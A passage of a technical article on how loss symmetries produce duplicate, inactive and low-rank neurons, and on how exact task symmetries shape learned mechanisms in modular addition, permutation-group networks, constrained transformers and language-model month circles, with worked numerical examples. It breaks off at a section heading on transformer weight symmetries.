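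An analyst can place the effects of both neurons on one signed scale, from less certain to more certain. But the identity s(x) − s(−x) = x does not apply, because each neuron activates under its own conditions, and both or neither can be active at once. The signed scale is also a simplification, because Gurnee and colleagues found that increasing the first neuron's activation sometimes made the model's output more certain.

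Other neurons in the same models show why opposite effects do not imply opposite inputs. Some raise the probability of a group of tokens, such as years, and others lower it. Those that lower it are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and neurons that raise the probability may be active then too.

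The paper does not establish whether GPT-2 has pairs of neurons with opposite incoming weights. Gurnee and colleagues looked for duplicates by comparing each neuron with the one whose weights were most similar, which would miss opposites. Finding sign-reversed pairs would require computing the most negative similarity for each neuron, as in Shang's analysis of AlexNet, and then comparing the biases and outgoing weights.

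## Duplicate and inactive neurons produced by symmetries of the loss

Trained networks often contain neurons that duplicate each other or do nothing, although random weights almost never make a neuron redundant. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) traces both kinds of neuron to what it calls mirror symmetry. The training loss, which measures the error that training reduces, has this symmetry when reflecting the network's weights leaves it unchanged. The symmetry exists even if the input images have none.

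### Reflecting the weights

Suppose two neurons have only one weight each, with values 3 and 1. Exchanging the neurons turns the point (3, 1) into (1, 3), which is its reflection in the diagonal line where the weights are equal. In general, a reflection turns the list of weights θ into

(I − 2nnᵀ)θ,

where I is the identity matrix and n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the mirror. For the exchange, n = (1, −1)/√2. Exchanging two complete neurons swaps every incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight with its counterpart, which takes several perpendicular reflections at once. If their vectors form the columns of a matrix O, the combined reflection is I − 2OOᵀ, and the mirror consists of all weights with Oᵀθ = 0. For the exchange, this means that the two neurons are identical.

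Flipping the signs of all of a tanh neuron's parameters is also a reflection, and it leaves them unchanged only if they are all zero.

Let s be the signed distance from the mirror. A reflection leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss is the same at s and −s, and its slope across the mirror is zero at s = 0. This holds for each training example, so no batch can push weights off the mirror. Two neurons that become exactly identical therefore stay identical for the rest of training.

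Weight decay draws the weights towards the mirror. It adds γ‖θ‖² to the loss, and moving to the nearest point on the mirror, a distance s away, reduces ‖θ‖² by s². For example, moving from (3, 1) to (2, 2) reduces it from 10 to 8. Ziyin proves that the nearest point on the mirror has a lower total loss once γ exceeds the increase in error divided by s². Under a mild condition on the loss, sufficiently strong weight decay puts every minimum on the mirror. But the proof of this second result uses weight decay so strong that only one minimum remains, and it must lie on every mirror at once. In a tanh network, all hidden neurons would then be zero. A useful network needs weaker weight decay, and the theorem does not determine which mirrors such a network will end up on.

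Training on random batches can have the same effect without weight decay. Near the mirror, each step multiplies s by a factor that depends on the batch. Suppose the factor is 1.5 for half the batches and 0.6 for the other half. The average is 1.05, so training on all the data at once would move the weights away from the mirror. But with random batches, one step of each kind multiplies s by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so 50 steps of each kind shrink s to about 0.5 per cent of its initial value. Ziyin's condition for this collapse is that the average logarithm of the factor's size is negative, assuming that the other weights change slowly. Chen, Kunin and colleagues had derived a similar condition a year earlier in *Stochastic Collapse* (2023). They point out that noise can hold the weights on a mirror even where the average loss would fall in both directions away from it.

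### How a useful neuron disappears

A model with two weights shows why the result can be exactly zero. Let u be the incoming weight of a linear neuron and w its outgoing weight, so that the neuron multiplies its input by uw. If the best multiplier is t, the loss with weight decay is

L(u, w) = (t − uw)² + c(u² + w²),

with t and c positive. For a given product p = uw, the penalty is smallest when u and w have the same size, and it then equals 2c|p|. A negative p only increases both terms, so it remains to minimise

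(t − p)² + 2cp for p ≥ 0.

The slope is 2(p − t + c), which is zero at p = t − c. If t > c, this is the best product, and u and w are both √(t − c) or both −√(t − c). Otherwise the slope is never negative for p ≥ 0, so the best product is 0, and the penalty makes both weights exactly zero.

With c = 0.2, a neuron with t = 1 keeps a product of 0.8. A neuron with t = 0.1 goes to zero, although keeping it would reduce the error, because the loss is 0.01 with both weights at zero and 0.0025 + 0.02 = 0.0225 with a product of 0.05. Without the symmetry, weight decay would only shrink the neuron. A single weight v with the loss (t − v)² + cv² settles at t/(1 + c), which is about 0.083 for t = 0.1, and never reaches zero for any finite c.

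Gradient descent moves the weights toward zero without reaching it. With t = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies small equal weights by 0.98, so a thousand steps shrink them by a factor of several hundred million. Experimenters therefore count weights as zero when they fall below a small threshold.

Label noise can take the place of c. Chen and colleagues analysed a single neuron trained without weight decay on labels with random noise. A tanh neuron collapses to zero if ηζ²/2 is greater than the absolute slope of the best-fitting straight line through the origin, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the strength of the noise. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a noise strength of 2, the threshold is 0.2, so a neuron with a slope of 0.1 would again collapse to zero.

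### Zeros, low rank and copies

Apart from its penalty term, the two-weight loss does not change when u becomes ρu and w becomes w/ρ. This rescaling symmetry leads to zeros because setting ρ = −1 reverses both signs, and the mirror of that reflection is u = w = 0. Ziyin's theorem requires the symmetry to hold for negative ρ, so it does not cover ReLU neurons. The calculation above still applies to them, because balancing the incoming and outgoing weights needs only a positive ρ.

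Rotation symmetry leads to low rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. The symmetry arises when the loss depends on two matrices U and W only through their product UW, since rotating the space between them changes neither the product nor the penalty. The threshold applies to each direction separately. If the loss has the same form as before, with c = 0.2, and the target product has singular values (the strengths of its directions) of 3, 1 and 0.1, then the best product has singular values of 2.8, 0.8 and 0, so the rank falls from 3 to 2.

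Permutation symmetry leads to identical neurons, which can be nonzero. Ziyin gives the example (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²). Its minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + γ), so with γ = 0.5 both weights are 0.4. Similarly, if two tanh neurons have the same incoming weights and biases, and their outgoing weights must sum to 6, the weight decay penalty is smaller for outgoing weights of 3 and 3 than for 5 and 1.

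Duplicate ReLU neurons can be harder to spot because their incoming weights may be proportional rather than equal. If one copy supplies 90 per cent of the pair's contribution to the next layer and the other supplies 10 per cent, the total penalty is the same as for an equal split, provided each copy balances its incoming and outgoing weights.

### Evidence from trained networks

Ziyin tested whether the symmetry leads to zero weights by adding it to models that lack it. A linear regression with 200 inputs, trained on noisy data without weight decay, did not produce a sparse solution at any learning rate. Replacing each weight with a product of two trainable weights produced sparse solutions at high learning rates. The same change to a ResNet18, a small convolutional classifier, left its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at roughly 93 per cent but made the weights very sparse. Setting all parameters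 below 10⁻⁶ to zero did not discernibly affect performance.

To study low rank, Ziyin instead removed a symmetry. In a trained product of two 200 × 200 matrices, stronger noise led to a lower rank. Adding the identity matrix to each factor broke the rotation symmetry, and the product kept its full rank. These comparisons are good evidence that the symmetry is the cause, because the models can represent the same functions with and without it. In small transformers, the two matrices that determine the attention scores also lost rank as weight decay increased. Their ranks fell together within a layer but not across layers, as expected, because only matrices in the same layer share a rotation symmetry.

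The evidence for identical neurons in Ziyin's ResNet18 is weaker. With a weight decay of 0.001, the 128 neurons of a late layer formed blocks with highly correlated activations on 2,000 test images. Such blocks were rare without weight decay. But two neurons can have correlated activations without having the same weights, for instance if they respond to the same class because of different cues.

Chen and colleagues compared the weights themselves. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using GELU in both to avoid ReLU's rescaling symmetry. The distance between two neurons in a layer was

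2‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / (‖wᵢ‖² + ‖wⱼ‖²),

which is 0 for identical weights and 2 for perpendicular ones. Several layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights. The researchers then compared the outgoing weights without sorting the neurons again, and the same clusters appeared. Neurons that merely respond to similar features would not have to match in both.

To count the independent neurons, they excluded those with incoming and outgoing weights below 10 per cent of the layer's maximum, and treated neurons as identical if their weights differed by no more than 10 per cent. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. In the VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests that the network did not need the extra channels. Changing the batch size had a more complicated effect,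 although the theory implies that smaller batches should cause more collapse because they are noisier.

The lost neurons may have been more harmful than useful. When Chen and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.1 for longer before lowering it to 0.01, fewer independent neurons remained, but the final test accuracy was higher. They suggest that collapse removes weak patterns that are mostly noise in the training data.

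Without noise or weight decay, exact duplicates seem to be uncommon in ordinary networks. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks of up to five hidden neurons on all the data at once. Between 10 and 30 per cent of runs ended with duplicates when the neurons had no biases, but almost none did when biases were included.

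### Training without the symmetries

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, propose a method called syre that stops the weights from getting trapped on a mirror. They draw a list of small random numbers θ₀ before training, keep it fixed, and minimise

ℓ(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖².

This is equivalent to ordinary training with weight decay towards θ₀ instead of zero. Two mirrored settings of the weights are now usually at different distances from θ₀, so their total losses differ. The researchers prove that this removes every reflection symmetry with probability 1 if the loss has countably many of them. Removing rotation symmetry, which involves infinitely many reflections, also requires a slightly different strength of weight decay for each parameter, though the random shift alone was enough in most of their experiments.

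The training objective no longer has the symmetry, but the network's function still does, so anyone interpreting the trained network can reorder its neurons without changing the output.

In the two-weight model with t = 0.1 and c = 0.2, weight decay towards u = 0.03 and w = −0.01 gives final weights of about 0.033 and 0.007. The neuron stays active, but the product of its weights is only about 0.0002. Breaking the symmetry can therefore turn an inactive neuron, which an analyst could delete, into one with a tiny effect that she has to examine or deliberately ignore.

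To test the trap, Ziyin and colleagues started a ReLU network with some identical neurons and trained it to read handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the more neurons were identical at the start, the higher the loss at which the network got stuck. Syre removed this dependence on the starting point. They also trained networks on ten successive versions of the digit task with scrambled pixels. An ordinary network lost rank and collapsed completely after the sixth version, while the syre network kept its accuracy.

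The researchers also applied syre to a ResNet-18 trained without labels on CIFAR-100. In the ordinary network, 70 per cent of the directions in the learned features had almost no variation, compared with none after syre. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the last layer's output rose from 22.2 per cent to between 30.7 and 32.5 per cent. Without syre, a classifier trained on the previous layer's output reached 46.8 per cent. The best syre result therefore closes about 42 per cent of the gap between the two layers, slightly less than the "about 50%" that the researchers attribute to symmetry. For a ResNet-18 trained with labels on CIFAR-10, small random shifts made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers did not examine whether the networks in any of these experiments became easier to interpret.

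### Merging neurons before reading a circuit

Duplicates can mislead someone who reads circuits from the weights. If six identical neurons each have an outgoing weight of 1, they act together like one neuron with a weight of 6, but a list of the largest weights would rank each of them below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 2. Removing one of the six would also change the output by only a sixth of their total contribution. The table shows how to simplify a layer, after any rescaling or sign flips needed to make the neurons comparable.

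| Neurons | Incoming weights and biases | Outgoing weights | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive neuron | Any | All zero | Delete it |
| Constant neuron | Incoming weights zero | Any | Move its output into the next layer's biases |
| Duplicates | Equal | Any | Keep one neuron with the summed outgoing weights |
| Cancelling group | Equal | Add up to zero | Delete the whole group |
| Near-duplicates with opposite effects | Nearly equal | Large, with opposite signs | Keep them and describe them together |
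| Transformed copies | Equal after transforming the input | Related by the same transformation | Keep them and describe them as a family |

The first four changes leave the network's function exactly the same. In a trained network the matches are only approximate, so the analyst also has to check how much each change affects the output.

This check matters when near-duplicate neurons have opposite effects. Suppose two tanh neurons have incoming weights of 1.01 and 0.99 and outgoing weights of 50 and −50. For an input of 1, they contribute 50 × (tanh 1.01 − tanh 0.99), or about 0.42, but merging them because they look like a cancelling group would give 0. Martinelli and van Meegen's group found that training often leads to such pairs, whose outgoing weights keep growing while their incoming weights converge. In the limit, the pair computes a linear function of the input multiplied by the slope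 of the activation function, which a single neuron cannot compute.

No published study appears to have compared interpretations of the same network before and after merging, so the benefit of merging for interpretation is inferred. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence. It trained several oversized networks to imitate a smaller one with known weights, then merged duplicate neurons and discarded redundant ones. This recovered the smaller network's weights, up to order, sign and scale, with less than 10 per cent too many neurons per layer. However, the method identifies the smaller network's neurons by finding weights that recur across the oversized networks, so it cannot be applied to a single trained network.

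In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that redundant parameters obscure a network's structure. They prove that removing certain redundancies also removes connections between layers. For duplicate neurons, their procedure amounts to the merge in the table. A network with fewer connections should be easier to understand, but they do not test this on people or on known circuits. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tested a broader method, which discards directions that do not affect the output and changes the coordinates of each layer. It produced interpretable features in small models of modular addition and image classification, but in two language models, including GPT-2 small, the features were no more interpretable than before. Because the method does more than merge duplicates, its failure in the language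 models does not show that merging is useless.

The rotated and mirrored copies in earlier sections should not be merged. The mirrored filters (2, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 2) are 1.6 apart on Chen's scale, close to the distance of 2 between perpendicular filters, and the distance falls to 0 only after one filter is flipped. Replacing both with one would erase the information about which side of the image was bright. By contrast, two neurons with the symmetric filter (−1, 2, −1) are duplicates if their biases match.

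Neighbouring members of a large family are harder to distinguish from duplicates, since two curve detectors only a few degrees apart may have similar weights. The rotation test for curve detectors can tell them apart, because only duplicates respond most strongly at the same angle.

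## Networks trained on modular addition and other tasks with exact symmetry

Some mathematical tasks have an exact symmetry that researchers know beforehand, whereas the symmetries that networks learn from photographs hold only roughly. For these tasks, researchers can work out what a symmetric solution looks like and compare it with the trained weights.

### Adding hours on a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps round. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Shifting either number forward by one hour shifts the answer forward by one hour. The twelve possible shifts form a group, and the task is exactly equivariant under this group.

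A network for this task takes two numbers and outputs a score for every possible answer. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that such networks learn Fourier features, which are waves that complete a whole number of cycles round the clock. A cosine wave and a sine wave with k cycles place hour a on a circle at the point

(cos(30° × k × a), sin(30° × k × a)).

At frequency k = 1, the hours are in their usual places on a clock face, 30 degrees apart. At k = 5, each hour is 150 degrees clockwise from the one before. A trained network uses a few of these frequencies.

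To add 1 and 2 at frequency 1, the network starts from the angles 30° and 60°. The addition formulas for cosines and sines give

cos(30° + 60°) = 0.866 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.866 = 0
sin(30° + 60°) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1.

The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, the position of 3 o'clock. The network scores a candidate answer by multiplying 0 by the candidate's cosine and 1 by its sine, then adding the products. The result is the cosine of the angle between the sum and the candidate, which is 1 for 3 o'clock, 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock, and −1 for 9 o'clock. Wrapping round needs no extra step, because for 11 + 2 the angles add to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

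With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores only 0.13 higher than the next-best answers, which are one hour away. Frequency 5 alone gives the same margin, but the next-best answers are five hours away. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the correct answer 2 points and the next-best answers, now two hours away, 1 point. A few frequencies can therefore separate the answers much better than one.

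The network also has to multiply cosines and sines, but each neuron only adds its inputs before applying the activation function. If the activation function were squaring, two neurons would be enough, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. Several ReLU neurons together can approximate the same product.

### Why shifts lead to waves

Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, proved that under certain conditions, if shifting a network's input doesn't change its output, the network's weights must be waves. The input has one number for each member of the group, so on the clock it is a list of 12 numbers. One condition is that shifting this list has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. The main condition, which resembles identifiability, is that if two weight settings compute the same function and each neuron's weights have the same overall size in both,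 the settings can differ only by a factor of length 1 for each neuron. The weights are complex numbers, so such a factor rotates all of a neuron's weights by the same angle.

On the clock, the proof takes a few lines. Let w(h) be a neuron's weight for hour h, and suppose the weights are not all zero. The output ignores shifts, so shifting the weights by an hour leaves the function unchanged. By the main condition, the shift must multiply all the neuron's weights by a single factor u:

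w(h + 1) = u w(h).

Twelve such steps lead back to the start, so u¹² = 1 and u must be a rotation by a multiple of 30 degrees. For example, if u is a rotation by 90 degrees and w(0) = 1, the real parts of the weights are 1, 0, −1, 0 and so on, which is a cosine with three cycles over the twelve steps. The imaginary parts form the matching sine.

Shahverdi's theorem about layerwise equivariance rests on similar reasoning but, unlike Marchetti's condition, allows a shift to exchange neurons. If a layer had twelve shifted copies of an arbitrary filter and the next layer added up their activations, the sum would also be invariant to shifts, and none of the filters would have to be a wave. A family of rotated curve detectors works this way. Exact symmetry therefore leads to Fourier features only if each neuron on its own has to respond to the shift.

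The theorem does not directly cover modular addition, because the answer shifts with the inputs. A related invariance does hold, since the score for a candidate answer c should stay the same when the first number and c both increase by one. Marchetti and colleagues cite modular arithmetic as an example of the pattern they want to explain. They apply the theorem to single fully connected layers and, "to an extent", to deep networks.

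For groups in which the order of combining members matters, matrices take the place of the waves. An irreducible representation assigns a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. It cannot be split into smaller representations. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle have two irreducible representations by single numbers and one by 2 × 2 matrices, with 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 entries in total.

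Weights of this form contain the group's multiplication table. In the clock example, with every w(0) set to 1, multiplying the weights for hours 1 and 2 frequency by frequency gives the weights for hour 3. Marchetti and colleagues proved that the whole table can still be recovered if the network is close enough to invariant and its weights are close enough to orthonormal (perpendicular and of equal length). They also trained a network to be invariant and read the table from its weights.

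### Two explanations for multiplying permutations

The group S₅ contains the 120 ways of rearranging five items, and S₆ contains the 720 ways of rearranging six. Multiplying two permutations means applying one after the other, and the order matters. This task has an exact symmetry on each side, because applying an extra permutation before the first one, or after the second, changes the answer by that same permutation.

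Three research teams studied this task with the same network design. Each ReLU neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to one that depends on the right permutation. Output weights then turn the activations into a score for every permutation in the group. The networks first memorise their training examples and only much later become accurate on new ones, a delay called grokking.

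In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks use irreducible representations. For S₅, the relevant matrices are often 4 × 4. In this account, the network turns both permutations into matrices, multiplies them, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer. The candidate's score is the trace of the final matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. For the 4 × 4 representation that comes directly from moving five items, the trace is the number of items left in place minus one. The correct answer leaves all five in place and scores 4, while the best wrong answers leave three in place and score 2.

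The same calculation works on the clock, where the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the cosine used above. Chughtai's group supported this account for S₅ by finding that each neuron's weights are combinations of the matrix entries of a single representation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found the same pattern but objected that the account does not explain how ReLU neurons multiply the matrices.

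Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks on S₅ and S₆ and arrived at a different algorithm, which uses subgroups. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as all permutations that leave item 1 in place. It divides the full group into blocks of equal size, called cosets. In S₅, this subgroup has five cosets of 24 permutations each, one for each position item 1 can move to.

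The simplest coset neurons distinguish even permutations, which take an even number of swaps, from odd ones. The product of two permutations is odd when exactly one of them is odd, and even otherwise. A neuron receives 1 from an even left permutation and −1 from an odd one, with the signs reversed for the right permutation. An even left and odd right permutation give 1 + 1 = 2, while two permutations of the same kind give 0. An odd left and even right permutation give −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so a second neuron with the opposite signs detects this case. The two activations add up to the absolute value of the first neuron's total input. Stander and colleagues found at least two such neurons in every network.

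Another neuron tests whether the product sends item 1 to place 5. Suppose the left permutation comes first and sends 1 to j, and the right permutation sends k to 5. The product sends 1 to 5 exactly when j = k. The left permutation contributes 6 − 2j and the right one 2k − 6, so the neuron's total is

(6 − 2j) + (2k − 6) = 2(k − j).

A positive activation therefore means that the product does not send 1 to 5, and the output weights raise the scores of permutations that send 1 elsewhere. As before, a second neuron with opposite signs activates when the total is negative. S₅ has 25 such pairs of item and place, and the pairs that hold determine the permutation.

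Stander's group measured how much one neuron's left input varied within each of the six cosets of a subgroup. They added up the six variances and divided the sum by the input's overall variance. After 100,000 training steps the ratio was 2.96, an average of about half the overall variance per coset. After 130,000 steps it was below 0.00001, so the input was practically constant within each coset. Almost every neuron had this property for some subgroup.

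Wu's group objects that many weights would fit this description without making the network accurate. For example, the five cosets could have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −2.01 instead of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, with the opposite values on the right. The total would still be zero exactly when j = k, but it would barely differ between j = 4 and j = 5. The coset account also leaves the output weights largely undetermined.

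### The unified account

In the 4 × 4 representation, the five items correspond to five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and every permutation of the items rearranges these points. Each point has a position along a fixed direction a. In Stander's example, these positions are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Wu and colleagues found sets of neurons that share the same direction and cover all 25 ordered pairs of points. The output weights depend on the same pairs.

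Adding the neurons gives the score of a candidate z for the product of x and y:

score = −Σ (b · πb′) ReLU(a · b − a · b′).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of points b and b′, and π = x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that remains after undoing x and y. If z is correct, π leaves every point in place. With vectors of length 1, b · b′ is 1 if the points are the same and −1/4 otherwise. For the correct answer, pairs of identical points contribute nothing because their ReLU term is zero, and every other pair contributes a quarter of its ReLU term. With the five values above, the positive differences are 2 (four times), 4 (three times), 6 (twice) and 8 (once). They add up to 40, so the correct answer scores a quarter of that, or 10.

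If z is wrong, π moves at least one point to a higher value. For that pair, b · πb′ becomes 1, and its contribution changes from a quarter of the ReLU term to the negative of the whole term. Swapping the points with values 4 and 2 changes one contribution from 0.5 to −2 and lowers the score to 7.5. No wrong answer scores higher, because the smallest upward move is 2.

Each rival account had identified part of this structure. Wu's group proved that a neuron's input weights have the new form exactly when they combine entries of a single representation and are constant on cosets. Their account also describes how the neurons work together and explains why the networks learn some representations more often than others of the same size. The 4 × 4 representation in this example needs five points and 25 neurons, but another 4 × 4 representation of S₅ needs ten points and 100 neurons.

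Both mechanisms fit the task's symmetry, which requires the score to depend only on π, as the trace and the sum over pairs both do. The trace gives every swap a score of 2, while the sum gives a score of 7.5 to a swap of neighbouring values and 0 to a swap of 4 and −4. A network that combines several directions a could even out these differences. Knowing the symmetry therefore narrows the search, but identifying the mechanism still requires examining how the neurons compute the score.

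### Proving accuracy from an explanation

To compare the explanations, Wu's group turned them into proofs that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the correct answer's lead, which is how far its score is above the next highest. The program then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 2.5 and the difference can reduce it by at most 2, the real network must give the correct answer. A false explanation may give a low bound, but never one above the true accuracy.

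Running all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs through the network also gives its accuracy, without any explanation. A good explanation should reduce the computation needed for the proof. By symmetry, the idealised network's lead is the same for every pair, so one pass is enough to calculate it. For a group with |G| members, the number of operations per neuron then grows with |G|² instead of |G|³.

Wu's group trained 100 networks on S₅. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave a mean accuracy of 100 per cent. The proof from the unified account took 0.75 seconds and gave a mean lower bound on accuracy of 50.4 per cent. The bound was near 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and zero for most of the others. It was at least 95 per cent for 45 networks.

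Many failures had an identifiable cause. In some networks, the pairs of points did not all share the same direction a, and these networks also had larger weights and a higher loss. In others, some pairs were missing. The researchers speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, similar to the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues had described ReLU neurons performing in modular addition. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average bound of 91.7 per cent. Networks with the same task, design and near-perfect accuracy can therefore use different mechanisms.

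The coset account gave a bound of zero for every network. Wu's group does not treat this as a refutation, because the way they turned the account into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Stander's experiments had tested the account by altering parts of a network. Wu's group repeated them on a network that the account could not describe, and the effects were in the same direction as Stander's. Passing such experiments is weaker support for an explanation than a tight bound, although failing them can count strongly against it.

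### Enforcing symmetry inside a transformer

For a more complicated task, researchers may not be able to read the algorithm from an ordinary network's weights. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a second network that had to respect the task's symmetries in every layer. The task was in-context classification. Each prompt contained 64 points, each with seven features and one of three labels, followed by an unlabelled query point. The rule for assigning labels changed with every prompt, so the transformer had to infer it from the examples.

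Reordering the features in the same way for every point should not change the answer, and renaming the labels should change only the answer's name accordingly. An ordinary transformer need not respect these symmetries inside its layers. One such transformer had accuracy competitive with standard classification methods, but its weight matrices had little visible structure.

In the constrained version, each layer shuffles the features among themselves and the labels among themselves, applies attention, and then undoes the shuffle. If Z is the layer's input, its output is

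Z + Attention(ZP)Pᵀ,

where P is a new random shuffle for every layer on every pass. Randomness is essential here. The weights could absorb a fixed shuffle, just as a layer absorbs a reordering of its neurons. With constantly changing shuffles, the network cannot rely on a special weight for any one feature or label.

After training, each layer's two combined weight matrices had a simple pattern. The researchers approximated each 10 × 10 matrix by two numbers, one for features and one for labels. Substituting these numbers into the attention formula gave an update rule for every layer:

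A = softmax(α X̃Xᵀ + γ ỸYᵀ)
X̃ ← X̃ + α′AX
Ỹ ← Ỹ + γ′AY

X and Y contain the features and labels of the examples, and X̃ and Ỹ also include the query. The products use labels with their average over the classes subtracted. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. Each layer therefore compares points by their features and labels, then adds a weighted average of the examples to every point.

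Suppose two examples have a single feature, which is 1 for the example of class A and −1 for the example of class B, and a query has the feature 0.5. The query's label starts at zero, so the weights depend only on the features at first. With α = 1, the weights are 0.73 on A and 0.27 on B. If α′ = 0.08 and γ′ = 0.1, the query's feature moves from 0.5 to about 0.54, and its label becomes about 0.023 for A and −0.023 for B. In the next layer, the label also shifts weight towards A, which strengthens the effect. This rule changes the features as well as the label, whereas earlier researchers had suggested that transformers classify by using gradient descent to improve a classifier while the features stay fixed.

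Lutz and colleagues compared the constrained transformers with ordinary ones on the same prompts. The probabilities the two kinds of transformer assigned to the correct class, averaged over five training runs, agreed with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their sensitivities to small changes in the query had a correlation above 0.95, and their sensitivities to individual examples had a correlation of about 0.8. On these measures, an ordinary and a constrained transformer were as similar as two ordinary ones. The extracted rule matched the ordinary transformers' outputs less closely, with an R² of about 0.9.

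The rule also led to the successful prediction that unlabelled examples should help by showing where the clusters of points lie. With eight labelled examples, adding up to 120 unlabelled ones raised a transformer's accuracy from about 75 to over 80 per cent. Constrained transformers trained on this task developed weights with the same pattern.

However, the researchers read the algorithm from the constrained transformer, which they trained separately. The ordinary transformer responds to its inputs in nearly the same way, so the rule is a good hypothesis about its layers, but the comparisons do not establish that it performs the same steps. Among the networks for S₅, for example, nearly all gave the same answers, but only about half fitted the unified account. One could test the hypothesis by checking whether each layer of the ordinary transformer contains the features and labels that the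 rule predicts, perhaps in different coordinates. The constraint could also exclude algorithms that work only by breaking the symmetry, and the researchers leave open when transformers need to break it. The transformers had only one attention head per layer and no other neurons, so it is unclear how far the method extends to full language models.

### Circles of months in language models

Circular representations also occur in models not trained on modular addition. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace this circle to the training text in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). If the frequency with which two months appear near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the text's statistics have the same shift symmetry as the clock.

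Their theory concerns word embeddings, which represent each word by a vector. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. Models such as word2vec approximately learn vectors whose products match the table

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance. For months, shift symmetry means that each entry depends only on the distance d between them, so we can write it as C(d). Applying the table to a cosine wave then gives

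Σ C(d) cos(30°(m + d)) = [Σ C(d) cos(30°d)] cos(30°m),

because the sine terms for d and −d cancel. The table changes only the wave's size. The same holds for the sine wave, so together they place the months on a circle. Suppose C is 2 for a month with itself, 1 for neighbouring months and 0 otherwise. The factor in brackets is then 3.73 for one cycle a year, 3 for two cycles and 0.27 for five. The slowest wave dominates, which is why a plot of the two strongest directions shows the months in calendar order.

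The predicted circle of months appeared in embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. "May" was out of place in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is also a verb. It was also out of place in Gemma when the prompt contained only the month, but the prompt "The month of the year is May" largely corrected this. Historical years form an open curve, as the theory predicts for a sequence that does not wrap around. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses so often that those years are not interchangeable with others.

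Karkada and colleagues then set the statistics for every pair of months to chance level, and the circle still appeared in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Other words, such as "ski" and "beach", occur more often with some months than with others, which is enough to restore the order. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore reflects seasonal patterns across the vocabulary, not only sentences that mention two months.

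Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other groups and measured how well it fit the months of the year in a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Averaging the statistics over all pairs of months the same distance apart still accounted for 87 per cent of the statistics' variation. The predicted positions in the first four dimensions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual ones, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the months. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, where the group includes reflections as well as shifts, the similarity in the leading plane was 0.98.

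The evidence for large language models is less direct because the theorems cover word embeddings, not transformer activations. Storan and colleagues tested whether the results extend to activations, using 188 stars and constellations in the 123-billion-parameter model Mistral Large 2. After alignment, the objects' positions in the activations had an average similarity of 0.92 with their positions in the sky, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled. But the angle between two objects accounted for only about half the variation in how similar their activations were, so the activations also encode other information.

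## Transformer weights that can change without changing the output

The circle of months in a language model lies in a plane that isn't aligned with individual activation coordinates, so researchers can find it without knowing what any single coordinate means. Many other findings about transformers concern specific coordinates, such as a feed-forward neuron or one entry of an activation vector. How much these findings tell us about the model depends on its parameter symmetries. If a symmetry can mix a coordinate with others without changing the output, a pattern in that coordinate may reflect only which of the equivalent sets of weights the model has.

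A transformer keeps a vector for every token, called the residual stream. Attention and feed-forward layers both read from this stream and add their results back to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) goes through a complete language model part by part and proves that many kinds of weight changes leave its function unchanged.

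### Queries, keys and values

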